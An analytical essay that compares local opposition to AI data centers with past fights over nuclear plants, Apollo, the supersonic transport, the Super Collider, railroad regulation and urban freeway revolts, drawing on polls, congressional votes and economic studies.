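Public opinion on AI has followed a pattern similar to that of nuclear power in the 1970s, when national support held steady while opposition to having a plant nearby grew. In 2026, concern about AI barely changed while opposition to local data centers rose, and more people opposed having a data center nearby than a nuclear plant. The nuclear case suggests that local opposition can grow for years without a matching change in national opinion.

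Fear of disaster is a weaker parallel. Safety was the most common reason people gave for opposing nuclear power, and a town could remove the danger of a local accident by keeping out a reactor, but keeping out a data center does not protect a town from a dangerous AI system. Most opponents of data centers instead mention water, power or pollution, problems that a developer can partly fix.

A serious AI accident could still change national opinion quickly. Three Mile Island shifted opinion on nuclear power by more than ten points within weeks, although it killed nobody, and opinion recovered only partly. AI companies might be more exposed than utilities were, because their systems have users everywhere and people might blame the whole industry for one company's failure.

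People use AI directly, which gives it some protection that nuclear power lacked. Chatbot users would notice a ban at once, whereas customers of a utility that canceled a reactor and burned coal instead noticed no difference except in their bills. But this protects chatbots more than any particular data center, since a chatbot works just as well from one in another state.

A local refusal hurts AI companies less than it hurt nuclear utilities, because a data center developer can often build elsewhere. The Long Island Lighting Company could not build its reactor in a distant state, because its customers were on Long Island. Data center developers lose this advantage if many places refuse at once or there isn't enough power available.

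Faster construction also gives opponents less time to organize, and companies don't have to forecast demand as far ahead. A utility in 1973 had to guess how much electricity people would use in 1983, while a company starting a data center needs to look only a few years ahead and can stop ordering chips if demand collapses.

The power supply for a data center does not adjust so quickly. A utility that builds plants and transmission lines for AI has to forecast demand decades ahead, much as utilities did in the 1970s. If the demand never comes, its other customers could end up paying for what it built, as customers on Long Island did for the Shoreham nuclear plant.

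## Apollo, the supersonic airliner and the Super Collider: programs that lived on votes in Congress

Apollo, the supersonic transport and the Superconducting Super Collider needed a new federal appropriation every year, whereas a utility could finish a nuclear reactor without asking Congress for construction money. Apollo cost about $25 billion, roughly eight times as much as the other two together, and most Americans doubted it was worth the money. Yet it was the only one of the three that Congress funded until it reached its goal. Weak public support is therefore not enough by itself to end a large technical project, even one that Congress could stop in any year.

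### The unpopular Moon program

In *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, Launius (2003) found only one poll in which most Americans thought Apollo was worth its cost. In that poll, from July 1969, when Apollo 11 landed, 53 percent thought so. Throughout the 1960s, 45 to 60 percent of Americans said the government was spending too much on space.

More Americans objected to the cost of the space program than to the Moon landing itself. The Monmouth University Polling Institute cites a Harris survey from July 1967 in which 43 percent favored landing an astronaut on the Moon and 46 percent were opposed. Only 34 percent thought the space program was worth $4 billion a year, while 54 percent did not. Many of those doubters may not have wanted cuts. In the summer of 1965, a third of Americans wanted a smaller space budget and 16 percent wanted a larger one, so about half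 wanted neither or had no opinion. Members of Congress who voted for Apollo did so despite complaints about its cost, but they did not face a widespread demand to stop it.

President Kennedy supported Apollo because he wanted to reach the Moon before the Russians, and Lyndon Johnson kept that goal after Kennedy's death. "I am not that interested in space," Kennedy told James Webb, the head of NASA, at a recorded White House meeting in November 1962. At its peak the program employed about 400,000 people, most of them at private contractors around the country, so many members of Congress had constituents who depended on it. *NASA's Quest for Human Spaceflight Popular Appeal* (Cowing, 2018) reports that a later study by Launius concluded that public support had mattered less to NASA than most people assumed and that a small base of supporters had advanced its work.

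NASA's spending still fell from about $5.9 billion in 1966 to $4.3 billion in 1969. By then the agency had paid most of the cost of developing the rocket and building the launch sites, and the Vietnam War and programs for the poor were competing for money. Public opinion changed much less than the budget. The share of Americans who wanted to cut space spending rose from a third to 40 percent in the three and a half years after the summer of 1965.

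The pattern of the cuts suggests that the race with the Soviet Union protected Apollo more than jobs did. NASA's budget was already shrinking in 1967, while contractors in many states still depended on the agency, so jobs alone did not protect it. Congress and the White House mainly cut plans for later flights and kept paying for the landing, which was the part that counted in the race. In 1970, after the United States had won, NASA canceled three of the remaining landings.

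### Eight sonic booms a day

In 1963 Kennedy committed the government to helping develop a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that would fly faster than sound. Britain and France were already building one, the Concorde, and the Soviet Union was building another. Under the American plan, the government would pay 75 percent of the development cost and the manufacturers would pay the rest.

A supersonic plane makes a shock wave that people along its whole route hear as a boom. The Federal Aviation Agency (FAA) flew military jets over Oklahoma City from February to July 1964 to find out how much of this noise Americans would tolerate. It chose the city without asking its residents or elected officials, according to Slate's *Oklahoma City sonic boom tests terrified residents in 1964* (2014). A quarter of the jobs there were in aircraft manufacturing, and the Chamber of Commerce held a dinner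 to celebrate. The FAA received 655 complaints in the first week.

The jets produced 1,253 booms, usually eight a day and none at night. Interviewers from the National Opinion Research Center spoke to nearly 3,000 residents three times each, and *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reports their answers. The interviewers presented the survey as a general one about life in the area, so that people would not exaggerate or hide their annoyance to influence the test. The table gives boom strength, in pounds per square foot of extra air pressure, for homes within eight miles of the flight path, but the percentages cover the whole area.

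| Period in 1964 | Median boom strength | Seriously annoyed | Felt like complaining | Could not accept eight booms a day indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 3–April 19 | 1.13 | 37% | 16% | 9% |
| April 20–June 14 | 1.23 | 44% | 23% | 19% |
| June 15–July 25 | 1.60 | 56% | 22% | 27% |

Most of the increase in annoyance came from stronger booms rather than from people growing tired of them. Borsky compared people who heard booms of about the same strength, roughly 1 to 1.1 pounds, at different times. They lived close to the flight path in the first period, 8 to 12 miles away in the second and 12 to 16 miles away in the third. In each group, 37 or 38 percent were seriously annoyed, even though the most distant group had by then heard booms for almost six months.

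The FAA recorded about 12,400 complaints, but only one in 12 seriously annoyed residents called, partly because 70 percent of residents did not know where to complain and few thought it would help. About 40 percent of residents believed the booms had damaged their homes, although engineers found no significant damage to the test houses they had fitted with instruments.

The figure of 27 percent who could not accept the booms may overstate opposition in Oklahoma City, because Borsky left out the 29 percent of residents who thought it improper to complain, and they reported less annoyance than the others. But the test had no night flights, and the booms were weaker than planned. People with ties to the aviation industry were about as annoyed as everyone else, so the city's economy probably did not make the result much more favorable.

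Borsky thought that a good information campaign could make the booms more acceptable. At the end of the test, 92 percent of people who thought both the plane and the local booms were necessary said they could live with the booms, compared with 57 percent of those who thought neither was necessary. But annoyance may also have changed what people believed, which a campaign would have had to overcome. Among residents who considered the SST absolutely necessary, the share who thought the local booms were necessary fell from about three-quarters to 55 percent as the booms became stronger.

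### How Congress ended the supersonic transport

Suisman argues in *The Great Boomdoggle* that sonic booms were the key to the opposition's victory. Until 1966 the campaign revolved largely around the Swedish aviation expert Bo Lundberg. The physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. National environmental groups joined in 1970 and added other objections, including airport noise and possible damage to the ozone layer.

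The House narrowly approved more money for the supersonic airliner in May 1970, but the Senate voted 52 to 41 in December to cut it off. The two chambers compromised by funding the plane until the following March. On March 18, 1971, the House reversed itself and voted 215 to 204 against further funds, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* reported. Six days later, the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the money. By then the government had invested $864 million over seven years, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Fate of S.S.T. in balance*.

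President Nixon lobbied hard for the supersonic airliner. Time's *The Congress* describes him telephoning one undecided Republican senator before the vote and writing to another. Seventeen Republican senators still voted against it. Seven of the 11 new senators opposed the plane, the same margin as among their predecessors, so the 1970 election did not cause the defeat in the Senate.

The best rival explanation is that the SST was a bad investment. Its costs had grown, and Boeing had abandoned its original design because the movable wings were too heavy and complex, HistoryLink reports. One House member withdrew support for the program because the contracts could leave the public with nothing for its $1.3 billion, according to the Congressional Record (1971). Britain and France finished the Concorde, but only 14 entered airline service.

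Sonic booms had also made the SST a worse investment. In 1970 the FAA proposed to ban civilian supersonic flights over land, which would have limited the plane mainly to ocean routes and given airlines reason to buy fewer. A senator who voted against the SST for purely financial reasons could therefore have been responding indirectly to the opposition.

The effect of national opinion is hard to judge. The Oklahoma City interviews are detailed, but they cover one city seven years before the vote. A change in House rules may have made members pay more attention to voters. Before 1971, members could vote on amendments to spending bills without having their names recorded, but new rules let them demand a recorded vote. A member who had quietly supported the plane in 1970 might have been less willing to do so in public.

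Supporters tried to revive the program in May, but the Senate rejected the funding by 58 to 37 and then voted 92 to 3 to repay the manufacturers and airlines that had invested, according to The Press' *S.S.T. vote* (1971). The program's director, William Magruder, had said in March that he did not expect private investors to keep it going, according to The Press' *S.S.T. project likely to die after Senate vote* (1971). Boeing immediately laid off 7,500 workers.

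### The Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) would have smashed protons together in a circular tunnel about 52 miles long so that physicists could study what matter is made of. Kevles writes in *Good-bye to the SSC* that more than half the states took steps to compete for it. The Energy Department chose Waxahachie, Texas, two days after George H. W. Bush, a Texan, won the 1988 presidential election. The site had scored well in a National Academy of Sciences review, and Texas had promised $1 billion.

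The states that lost the collider to Texas kept supporting it at first. In 1989 the House voted 331 to 92 to go ahead with construction, according to Riordan (2016). The choice of Texas did more harm later, when costs rose and the collider had few defenders elsewhere. By 1991, universities in about 30 states had received research money, but most of the money for equipment and construction, a much larger sum, went to only five states. Representative Sherwood Boehlert of New York, who led the opposition, said the project's supporters came from "Texas, Texas, Texas, Texas, and Louisiana", and perhaps California.

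In 1989 Congress accepted a cost of $5.9 billion for the Super Collider. Design changes then raised the official estimate to $8.2 billion, and by 1993 it was almost $11 billion. Part of the last increase came from President Clinton's plan to extend construction by three years, which lowered the annual cost but raised the total. Foreign governments were supposed to contribute $1.7 billion, but by 1992 the only pledge was India's, for $50 million in goods and services.

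Higher costs also turned some physicists against the project. A 1990 budget law capped total spending on research and other discretionary programs, so more money for the collider could mean less for other science. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied solids, told Congress that his field produced more practical benefits per dollar.

The House voted to end the Super Collider in June 1992, but the Senate saved it. The House voted to end it again in June 1993, and the Senate again refused. On October 19 the House rejected the collider by 282 to 143, and two days later negotiators from the two chambers agreed to end it. The project spent about $2 billion and left some buildings and 14.7 miles of tunnel, according to Time's *The $2 Billion Hole*. Congress used the $640 million set aside for the next year to close it down.

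Public opinion of the collider seems to have played little part, because few people knew much about it. The closest polling evidence is a Harris survey in The Scientist, in which 49 percent of adults named medical research as the most valuable of eight fields, which did not include physics. Even members of Congress found the project hard to follow. *Looking Back* (1993), from the American Institute of Physics, quotes one who told an Energy Department official, "we don't know a damn thing."

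Voters did influence the outcome through their concern about the federal deficit. Many of the 113 new House members elected in 1992 had promised to cut spending, and 81 of the 113 voted against the collider in October 1993. But returning members also opposed it, by 200 to 111, so it would have lost without the newcomers.

Kevles considers the end of the Cold War more important. Physicists had received generous funding since 1945 because Congress linked their work to national security, and the collider had no direct military use. Senator Dave Durenberger of Minnesota said he would have kept funding it if it had strengthened the country against a rival like the Soviet Union. Riordan, by contrast, argues that the collider was too large and expensive for one country to pursue mostly alone.

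The space station had many of the collider's problems but survived the same Congress. AIP notes that it supported far more jobs in far more places. Even so, the House came within one vote of ending it in June 1993, according to AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993).

### What a yearly vote does

An appropriation runs out unless Congress renews it. Opponents can therefore end a program by blocking the renewal, without passing a law against it, and they can try again every year. The table shows how many members would have had to change sides to reverse each vote.

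| Vote | Result | Members who would have had to switch |
|---|---|---|
| House, March 1971, to end SST funding | 215–204 | 6 |
| Senate, March 1971, to restore SST funding | 46–51 | 3 |
| House, June 1992, to end the collider | 232–181 | 26 |
| House, June 1993, to end the space station | Failed by one vote | 1 |
| House, June 1993, to end the collider | 280–150 | 65 |
| House, October 1993, to end the collider | 282–143 | 70 |

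A small shift in Congress was enough to end the SST. The shift against the collider was larger, and it lost by a wide margin only four years after 331 members had voted for it. Annual funding mattered in the collider's case because the project still needed money when its support collapsed. If Congress had paid for all of it in 1989, opponents would have had to pass a bill to take the money back, and Bush could have vetoed it.

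The longer a project takes to build, the more likely it is to lose its funding before it is finished. If a project has a 90 percent chance of being funded each year, and the years are independent, its chance of being funded ten years in a row is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. Clinton's slower schedule made each year's request for the collider smaller but added three years in which Congress could vote to end its funding.

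The European research organization CERN completed its Large Hadron Collider even though the cost rose by more than half, from 2.8 billion to 4.3 billion Swiss francs. Riordan points out that the project answered to a council of member governments and did not face annual fights over whether it should continue. The method of funding was not the only difference, since the European collider was also smaller than the American Super Collider, used an existing tunnel and had money from more than 20 countries.

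### How much of this applies to AI

When Congress stopped funding the supersonic airliner, private investors did not replace the money. AI companies pay for their own buildings and chips, so Congress cannot stop them by refusing to fund them.

Federal contracts give Congress little control over the industry's total investment. In 2022 the Defense Department awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion combined through 2028. The four largest AI spenders invested more than 20 times that amount in the third quarter of 2026. A canceled contract could still hurt a smaller AI developer or make other customers doubt its products.

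The industry would be more exposed to public opinion if it needed public money to continue. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested that the federal government might guarantee some of the industry's financing, then said the company was not seeking a guarantee. Lawmakers who approved one would have to defend it to voters who dislike data centers, much as members of Congress had to defend the SST.

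Unlike an appropriation, tax relief usually continues until a legislature repeals it or it expires. The 2025 federal budget law, for example, permanently allows companies to deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the year they start using it. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, a company that buys a $600,000 server can save $126,000 in tax that year, instead of $21,000 a year if it spread the deduction evenly over six years. The total is the same, but the company gets the money sooner. Opponents would have to pass a new law to end this benefit, so supporters can keep it by blocking that law.

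State tax exemptions may be easier to attack because voters can connect them to particular buildings. *Texans' Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI* (Henson, 2026) lists state subsidies among the reasons Texans may oppose data centers. But repealing the exemptions would not stop construction the way Congress stopped the collider by cutting off its funding.

Voters have even less direct influence over export policy. The Commerce Department uses rules and licenses to decide which foreign buyers may have advanced chips, and it does not need a yearly vote in Congress. Stricter limits would reduce chip makers' sales abroad but might leave more chips for American data centers. Public hostility to AI could therefore lead to tighter export rules without slowing data center construction at home.

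### Rivalry as a shield

Competition with the Soviet Union protected Apollo until the landing, and the collider lost much of its protection when that competition ended. The SST had foreign rivals too, and at first the argument that the United States had to keep up with them worked on the public. About a third of Oklahoma City residents called the plane absolutely necessary, but about 60 percent said it would be necessary if Britain, France and the Soviet Union had one. Nixon still made a similar argument in 1970, praising the country's technological leadership in his *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*. The argument did not save the plane, probably because falling behind in airliners seemed less dangerous than falling behind in missiles and rockets.

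The case for AI is closer to Apollo's, because its supporters say that China could gain a military advantage. But most voters do not think this justifies more data centers. In a June 2026 poll of 2,585 registered voters for The Center Square, a news service, 54 percent said that data centers were not worth the strain on local electricity, water and infrastructure. Only 29 percent said instead that building more was important for national security and competition with China. Even Trump's voters were against, by 44 to 41 percent. The Rainey Center, a policy group, tested eight arguments for data centers and found that taxes, jobs and lower inflation persuaded voters more than China did.

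Despite those results, rivalry may still offer AI some protection. Most Americans in the 1960s opposed paying to send astronauts to the Moon, and the race with the Soviet Union helped Apollo mainly by persuading presidents and Congress. Fear of China could likewise keep federal tax breaks in place or defeat a national moratorium even if most voters remain unconvinced. It is less useful at a county zoning hearing, where officials are not responsible for national defense.

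## Railroads and urban highways: networks that were regulated or rerouted

American railroad companies built nearly 13,000 miles of track in 1887, more than in any other year. That February, Congress put them under a federal regulator after more than a decade of complaints about their rates. In the 1960s, residents of dozens of cities fought highways planned through their neighborhoods. Both networks kept growing, but railroads had to accept rules on prices, and highway builders had to move or drop some routes.

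### The farmers' complaint

Railroads are the best precedent for how companies are financing AI, because private investors paid for most of them, with some help from public land grants and loans. The farmers who campaigned against the railroads objected to what the companies charged. They did not want fewer railroads, because they needed trains to reach their markets.

Big cities usually had several competing railroad lines. Four ran between Chicago and New York, according to *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1993). Many places in between had only one line, which could charge far more. The Wabash railroad, for example, charged 15 cents per 100 pounds to carry goods from Peoria, Illinois, to New York, but 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer.

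Farmers organized through the Grange, a national association of farm families, and elected sympathetic state legislators. In the 1870s, several midwestern states passed "Granger laws" that capped railroad rates or banned some forms of price discrimination.

The companies challenged the laws in court and lost. In 1877 the Supreme Court upheld Illinois's limits on grain elevator prices in *Munn v. Illinois* and railroad laws in related cases. According to the University of Groningen's *The Granger Laws*, the Court reasoned that businesses the public depends on "must submit to be controlled by the public for the common good". The Court also ruled that states could regulate railroads where Congress had not acted. State commissions that set electricity rates, including those for data centers, still rely on the principle that some private businesses affect the public enough to justify price regulation.

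In October 1886, the Supreme Court took back much of the states' power to regulate railroads. Illinois had penalized the Wabash railroad for its higher charge from Gilman, but the Court ruled that only Congress could regulate shipments between states. More than three-quarters of railroads crossed state lines, according to a Macmillan history textbook, so most of the states' rules no longer covered the most important traffic.

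The Interstate Commerce Act, which President Cleveland signed on February 4, 1887, made railroads the first federally regulated industry, according to Schlager Group's *Interstate Commerce Act*. The act created a five-member commission to investigate complaints. It also banned pools, in which competing railroads shared traffic or revenue to keep rates high, and barred companies from charging more for a short trip than for a longer one on the same line under similar conditions.

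The *Wabash* decision probably affected when the act passed more than whether it passed. By the summer of 1886, the House and Senate had each already supported a bill and were arguing over which version to adopt. Poole and Rosenthal agree with the historian Gabriel Kolko that Congress would have passed some form of regulation anyway.

### Whom the regulation served

Kolko argued in the 1960s that railroad managers themselves wanted federal regulation because competitors kept breaking their private rate agreements. Some managers did ask Congress to act, as did farm groups and other businesses, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*. Kolko's critics Bradley and Donway, writing for Econlib, argue instead that railroads operating across the continent accepted stricter regulation in exchange for consistent national rules. Some AI companies have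 a similar reason to want one federal law in place of many state laws.

The votes in Congress do not suggest that railroads controlled the outcome. In July 1886, the House voted 134 to 104 for a stricter bill over one friendlier to the railroads, and members from the former Confederacy favored the stricter bill 57 to 4. Poole and Rosenthal found that members' general positions on economic policy predicted their votes better than measures of their districts' economic interest in railroads did. Many supporters seem to have voted out of broad distrust of large northern corporations.

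The final law was a compromise. It included the ban on pools and the rule on short trips, which railroads had opposed, but it also created a commission, which they preferred to rules that only courts would enforce. A railroad could comply with the short-trip rule by lowering Gilman's rate to 15 cents or by raising Peoria's to 25, so the rule might help one town's farmers at the expense of another's. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast studied the act's effect on stock prices in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* and concluded that the public-interest and private-interest accounts complement each other.

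Railroads' support is easier to see in later laws. In 1903 they backed the Elkins Act, which strengthened the ban on the secret discounts that large shippers had been forcing them to give. The industry had come to accept a federal regulator, but many railroads fought giving the commission power to set maximum rates, which Congress did in 1906.

### What stopped railroad construction

Financial crashes did far more than public anger to halt railroad building. In September 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after investing heavily in the Northern Pacific Railway. Credit became scarce, and annual construction fell by more than two-thirds between 1872 and 1875. Construction collapsed even in states without Granger laws, which railroad companies blamed for frightening investors.

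Companies resumed building when credit returned, despite the state laws that *Munn* had upheld. The next long slowdown followed the panic of 1893, when railroads with about a quarter of the country's track went into receivership, a form of bankruptcy. By the middle of the decade, the industry was adding only about 2,000 miles of track a year, roughly a sixth of the 1887 peak.

Regulation may have made some lines less profitable, and construction slowed after 1887. But the companies had also borrowed heavily to build competing lines that traffic could not support. For AI companies that now rely more on debt, a loss of investor confidence could likewise stop construction faster than a change in public opinion would.

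### How the Interstates reached the cities

Funding for the Interstate Highway System did not depend on yearly votes like the one that ended the Super Collider. The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956 set aside fuel and other vehicle taxes in a Highway Trust Fund, which paid 90 percent of construction costs, and states paid the rest.

State highway engineers chose the routes under the supervision of the federal Bureau of Public Roads, and residents had little power to change them. According to *The Interstates and the Cities* (Mohl 2008), a single interchange in Miami took up 40 square blocks and destroyed the Black business district and the homes of about 10,000 people, and freeways in Cleveland had displaced some 19,000 people by the early 1970s.

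San Francisco was the first city to reject freeways on a large scale. Its elevated Embarcadero Freeway blocked the view of the Ferry Building and the bay. In January 1959, a month after the road opened, the city's Board of Supervisors voted against seven of nine planned freeways, giving up $280 million in federal money, according to Streetsblog's *The Incomplete Freeway Revolt* (2025). The board could block the freeways because California law required a city's agreement before the state could close its streets for one.

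Resistance to urban freeways spread to at least 50 cities. The US Department of Transportation counted 123 freeway revolts between October 1967 and June 1968. Opponents stopped an expressway beside the French Quarter in New Orleans, the Inner Belt in Boston, the Lower Manhattan Expressway in New York and most of the freeways planned for Washington, D.C.

Mohl gives much of the credit to federal officials. Alan Boyd, the first transportation secretary, publicly called the revolts "a good thing". His successor, John Volpe, a former road builder, surprised his old allies by canceling even more routes. But new laws, lawsuits and local opposition had also made those routes harder to build. The transportation scholar Alan Altshuler described the opponents as "minority actors who achieved influence largely by maximizing their nuisance potential". That description also fits the opponents in the nuclear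 licensing cases.

### The rules that followed

Congress, federal agencies and the courts gradually gave opponents more ways to challenge a route.

| Year | Change | What opponents gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Highway act, with planning rules in force from 1965 | States had to plan urban roads with local governments and help displaced households relocate |
| 1966 | Protection for parks and historic sites | Grounds to sue if a state had not considered other routes |
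| 1968 | Federal rule requiring two hearings | A hearing on the route before the one on its design |
| 1968 | Highway act | States had to provide replacement housing before taking homes |
| 1970 | National Environmental Policy Act | A study of each major federal project's environmental effects, which opponents could challenge in court |
| 1971 | Supreme Court decision on Overton Park, Memphis | Closer review by judges of officials' decisions |
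| 1973 | Highway act | A way to trade a planned freeway for mass transit |

Before the 1973 law, states kept unwanted urban highway segments in their plans for fear of losing the federal money, according to the Federal Register (2003). The law let a governor and local officials jointly ask to withdraw a segment and receive an equal sum for buses or rail. In 1976 Congress let them spend the money on other roads as well.

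This replacement money came from general revenue. The same act let cities use a little of the Highway Trust Fund for transit, but over the next three years, transit received $1 billion under the act's main provisions, while highways received $19 billion from the trust fund.

The Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate Withdrawal-Substitution Program* (1998) lists 343 miles that states gave up under the 1973 law and its amendments, less than 1 percent of the 42,500-mile system. But these urban miles were expensive. Their original cost of $9.8 billion equaled about 12 percent of the federal government's 1975 estimate for the whole system, though the two sets of estimates come from different years. States received $8.2 billion for substitute highways and $6.7 billion for transit, so more than half of the replacement money went to roads.

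Meanwhile, the Interstate network grew from 29,335 miles open to traffic in 1970 to 41,120 in 1980, according to Weiss (2008), in *How Many Interstate Programs Were There?*. Under an earlier program, states withdrew 93.6 miles of mostly urban routes and used that mileage, plus extra mileage that Congress had authorized, to designate 481 miles of new routes. Mileage from San Francisco's canceled freeways, for example, went toward the Century Freeway in Los Angeles.

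### Who managed to move a road

A freeway's harms fall mostly on the people who live beside it, while drivers across the region benefit. *Freeway Revolts!* (Brinkman and Lin, 2022) estimated that in Chicago, being next to a freeway made a neighborhood 18 percent less attractive to live in, apart from the effect on commuting. Nearly all of that loss disappeared within 2.4 miles of the freeway. People in central neighborhoods also gained little from faster commutes because they already lived near jobs, so they had good reason to oppose a road that suburban drivers wanted.

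In *Freeway Revolts!* (2019), an earlier version of the study, the economists Brinkman and Lin tested which neighborhoods avoided freeways. They compared a 1955 federal plan for urban routes with what states built in 50 metropolitan areas. For each of 14,930 census tracts, they measured the distance to the nearest planned freeway and to the nearest completed one. If states had followed the plan exactly, the correlation between the two distances would have been 1.

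Within 10 miles of city centers, the correlation was 0.85 for freeways that opened between 1955 and 1957, but it had fallen to 0.68 by 1993. The decline was smaller with the suburbs included. Planners had not expected the revolts and did not rush to finish the most contested roads first, so the delay gave some neighborhoods time to organize.

Brinkman and Lin estimated how the makeup of a tract's population in 1950 affected its chance of getting a freeway. In the 1955 plan, Black neighborhoods were no more likely to get one than white neighborhoods with similar education, income, density and geography. By 1966, an all-Black neighborhood was over 6 percentage points more likely to have one than a similar all-white neighborhood. By 1967, a neighborhood one standard deviation above its area's average in college graduates was 3.7 points less likely to have a freeway. Income and house prices made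 little difference once the estimates accounted for race and education.

This pattern suggests that the new hearings and lawsuits helped people who knew how to use them. But the estimates have wide margins of error, and the study lacks a complete record of where protests took place. Cost could also explain some of the changes, because later freeways were more likely to follow rivers and old rail lines, where land was easier to acquire. Cheaper land could have drawn engineers to Black neighborhoods as well.

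The revolts were only part of the reason highways burdened some neighborhoods more than others. The 1955 plan already favored routes through less-educated neighborhoods, and a 1957 design manual suggested routes through "blighted" areas. The Metropole's *The Myth and the Truth about Interstate Highways* (2021) disputes the familiar story that builders made innocent mistakes that protests then corrected.

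Interstate 40 in Tennessee shows how the new rules could favor some places over others. In Memphis, opponents of a route through Overton Park won at the Supreme Court in 1971, and the state never built that segment. Nashville residents had sued in federal court to keep the same highway out of a Black neighborhood, and lost. The Memphis group could use the 1966 law protecting parks, but no similar law protected the homes and businesses in a Black neighborhood.

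Weaker neighborhoods sometimes won. Officials in Washington shifted one planned freeway from a wealthy white area to a poor Black one. Boyd objected to a policy that would "take the property of poor people and leave everybody else alone". Black and white residents campaigned together against the city's freeways, and officials eventually abandoned almost all of them.

### Are data centers following the same pattern?

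At least one data center project has clearly moved this way. Mahoney (2026) reports in *After White Town Rejected Data Center, Developers Targeted Black Area* that developers failed to build a large campus in a mostly white Georgia county, then proposed a similar one near Black residents in Colleton County, South Carolina. The plan includes nine data centers on a site the size of 1,200 football fields.

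Broader evidence is mixed. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative's *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* found that people living within a mile of EPA-regulated data centers were disproportionately people of color, but usually not disproportionately poor. The sample covered only about 10 percent of US data centers, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *The AI data center boom will harm the health of communities*. Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State's Data Centers* reports that over half of the 81 Washington data centers studied were in environmental justice areas, where health risks and social disadvantages overlap.

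Nationally, however, data centers are not systematically located in poorer or less white communities. Population density predicts their location better. Planned data centers are going into census tracts about a fifth as dense as tracts that have none. Small rural counties may therefore have the least power to refuse them, whatever their residents' race or income, because they have few voters and little money for lawyers.

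Poorer neighborhoods may also be resisting data centers more than richer ones. *Working-class areas resist data centers 5x more than wealthy ones* describes an analysis by a researcher named Holtzman, who combined census data with a list of current and proposed projects. In the poorest quarter of neighborhoods on the list, 19 percent of projects met resistance, compared with 3.8 percent in the wealthiest quarter. Gadget Review's *Working-Class Neighborhoods Are Resisting Data Centers* adds that developers canceled 28.2 percent of the projects that met resistance and 5.2 percent of the others.

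These figures do not fit the idea that only well-off communities can organize. But they do not show that protest caused the cancellations, because residents have more time to organize against a project that is already struggling. Wealthy areas may also attract smaller or less disruptive data centers, which residents would have less reason to oppose.

None of these comparisons directly tests whether opposition moves data centers to weaker communities. Developers chose many of the existing sites before opposition was common, so a map of those sites doesn't show where rejected projects went. A better test would follow each rejected project to its next site and compare the two communities' income, race, education and population. Brinkman and Lin were able to make a similar comparison for highways because the 1955 plan showed where the roads were supposed to go, but no such national plan exists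 for data centers.

Data centers also differ from freeways in that they are mostly built on open land, while freeways destroyed thousands of homes. Where neighbors object mainly to noise or water use, the dispute resembles the one over railroads, whose customers wanted better terms.

A data center developer can move a project more easily than a highway department could. A highway around Memphis had to connect with the road on each side of the city, so engineers had to find another route nearby or leave a gap. A data center can move to another state, where the community that receives it may never have heard of the one that refused it. That makes a joint campaign like Washington's much harder to organize.

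Refusing a data center also costs a county more than refusing a freeway cost a city after 1973. Boston could give up the Inner Belt and use the money for transit, but a county that rejects a data center gives up the tax revenue and gets nothing in exchange. A poor county may therefore accept a project that a richer one would turn down, even if residents of both dislike it equally.
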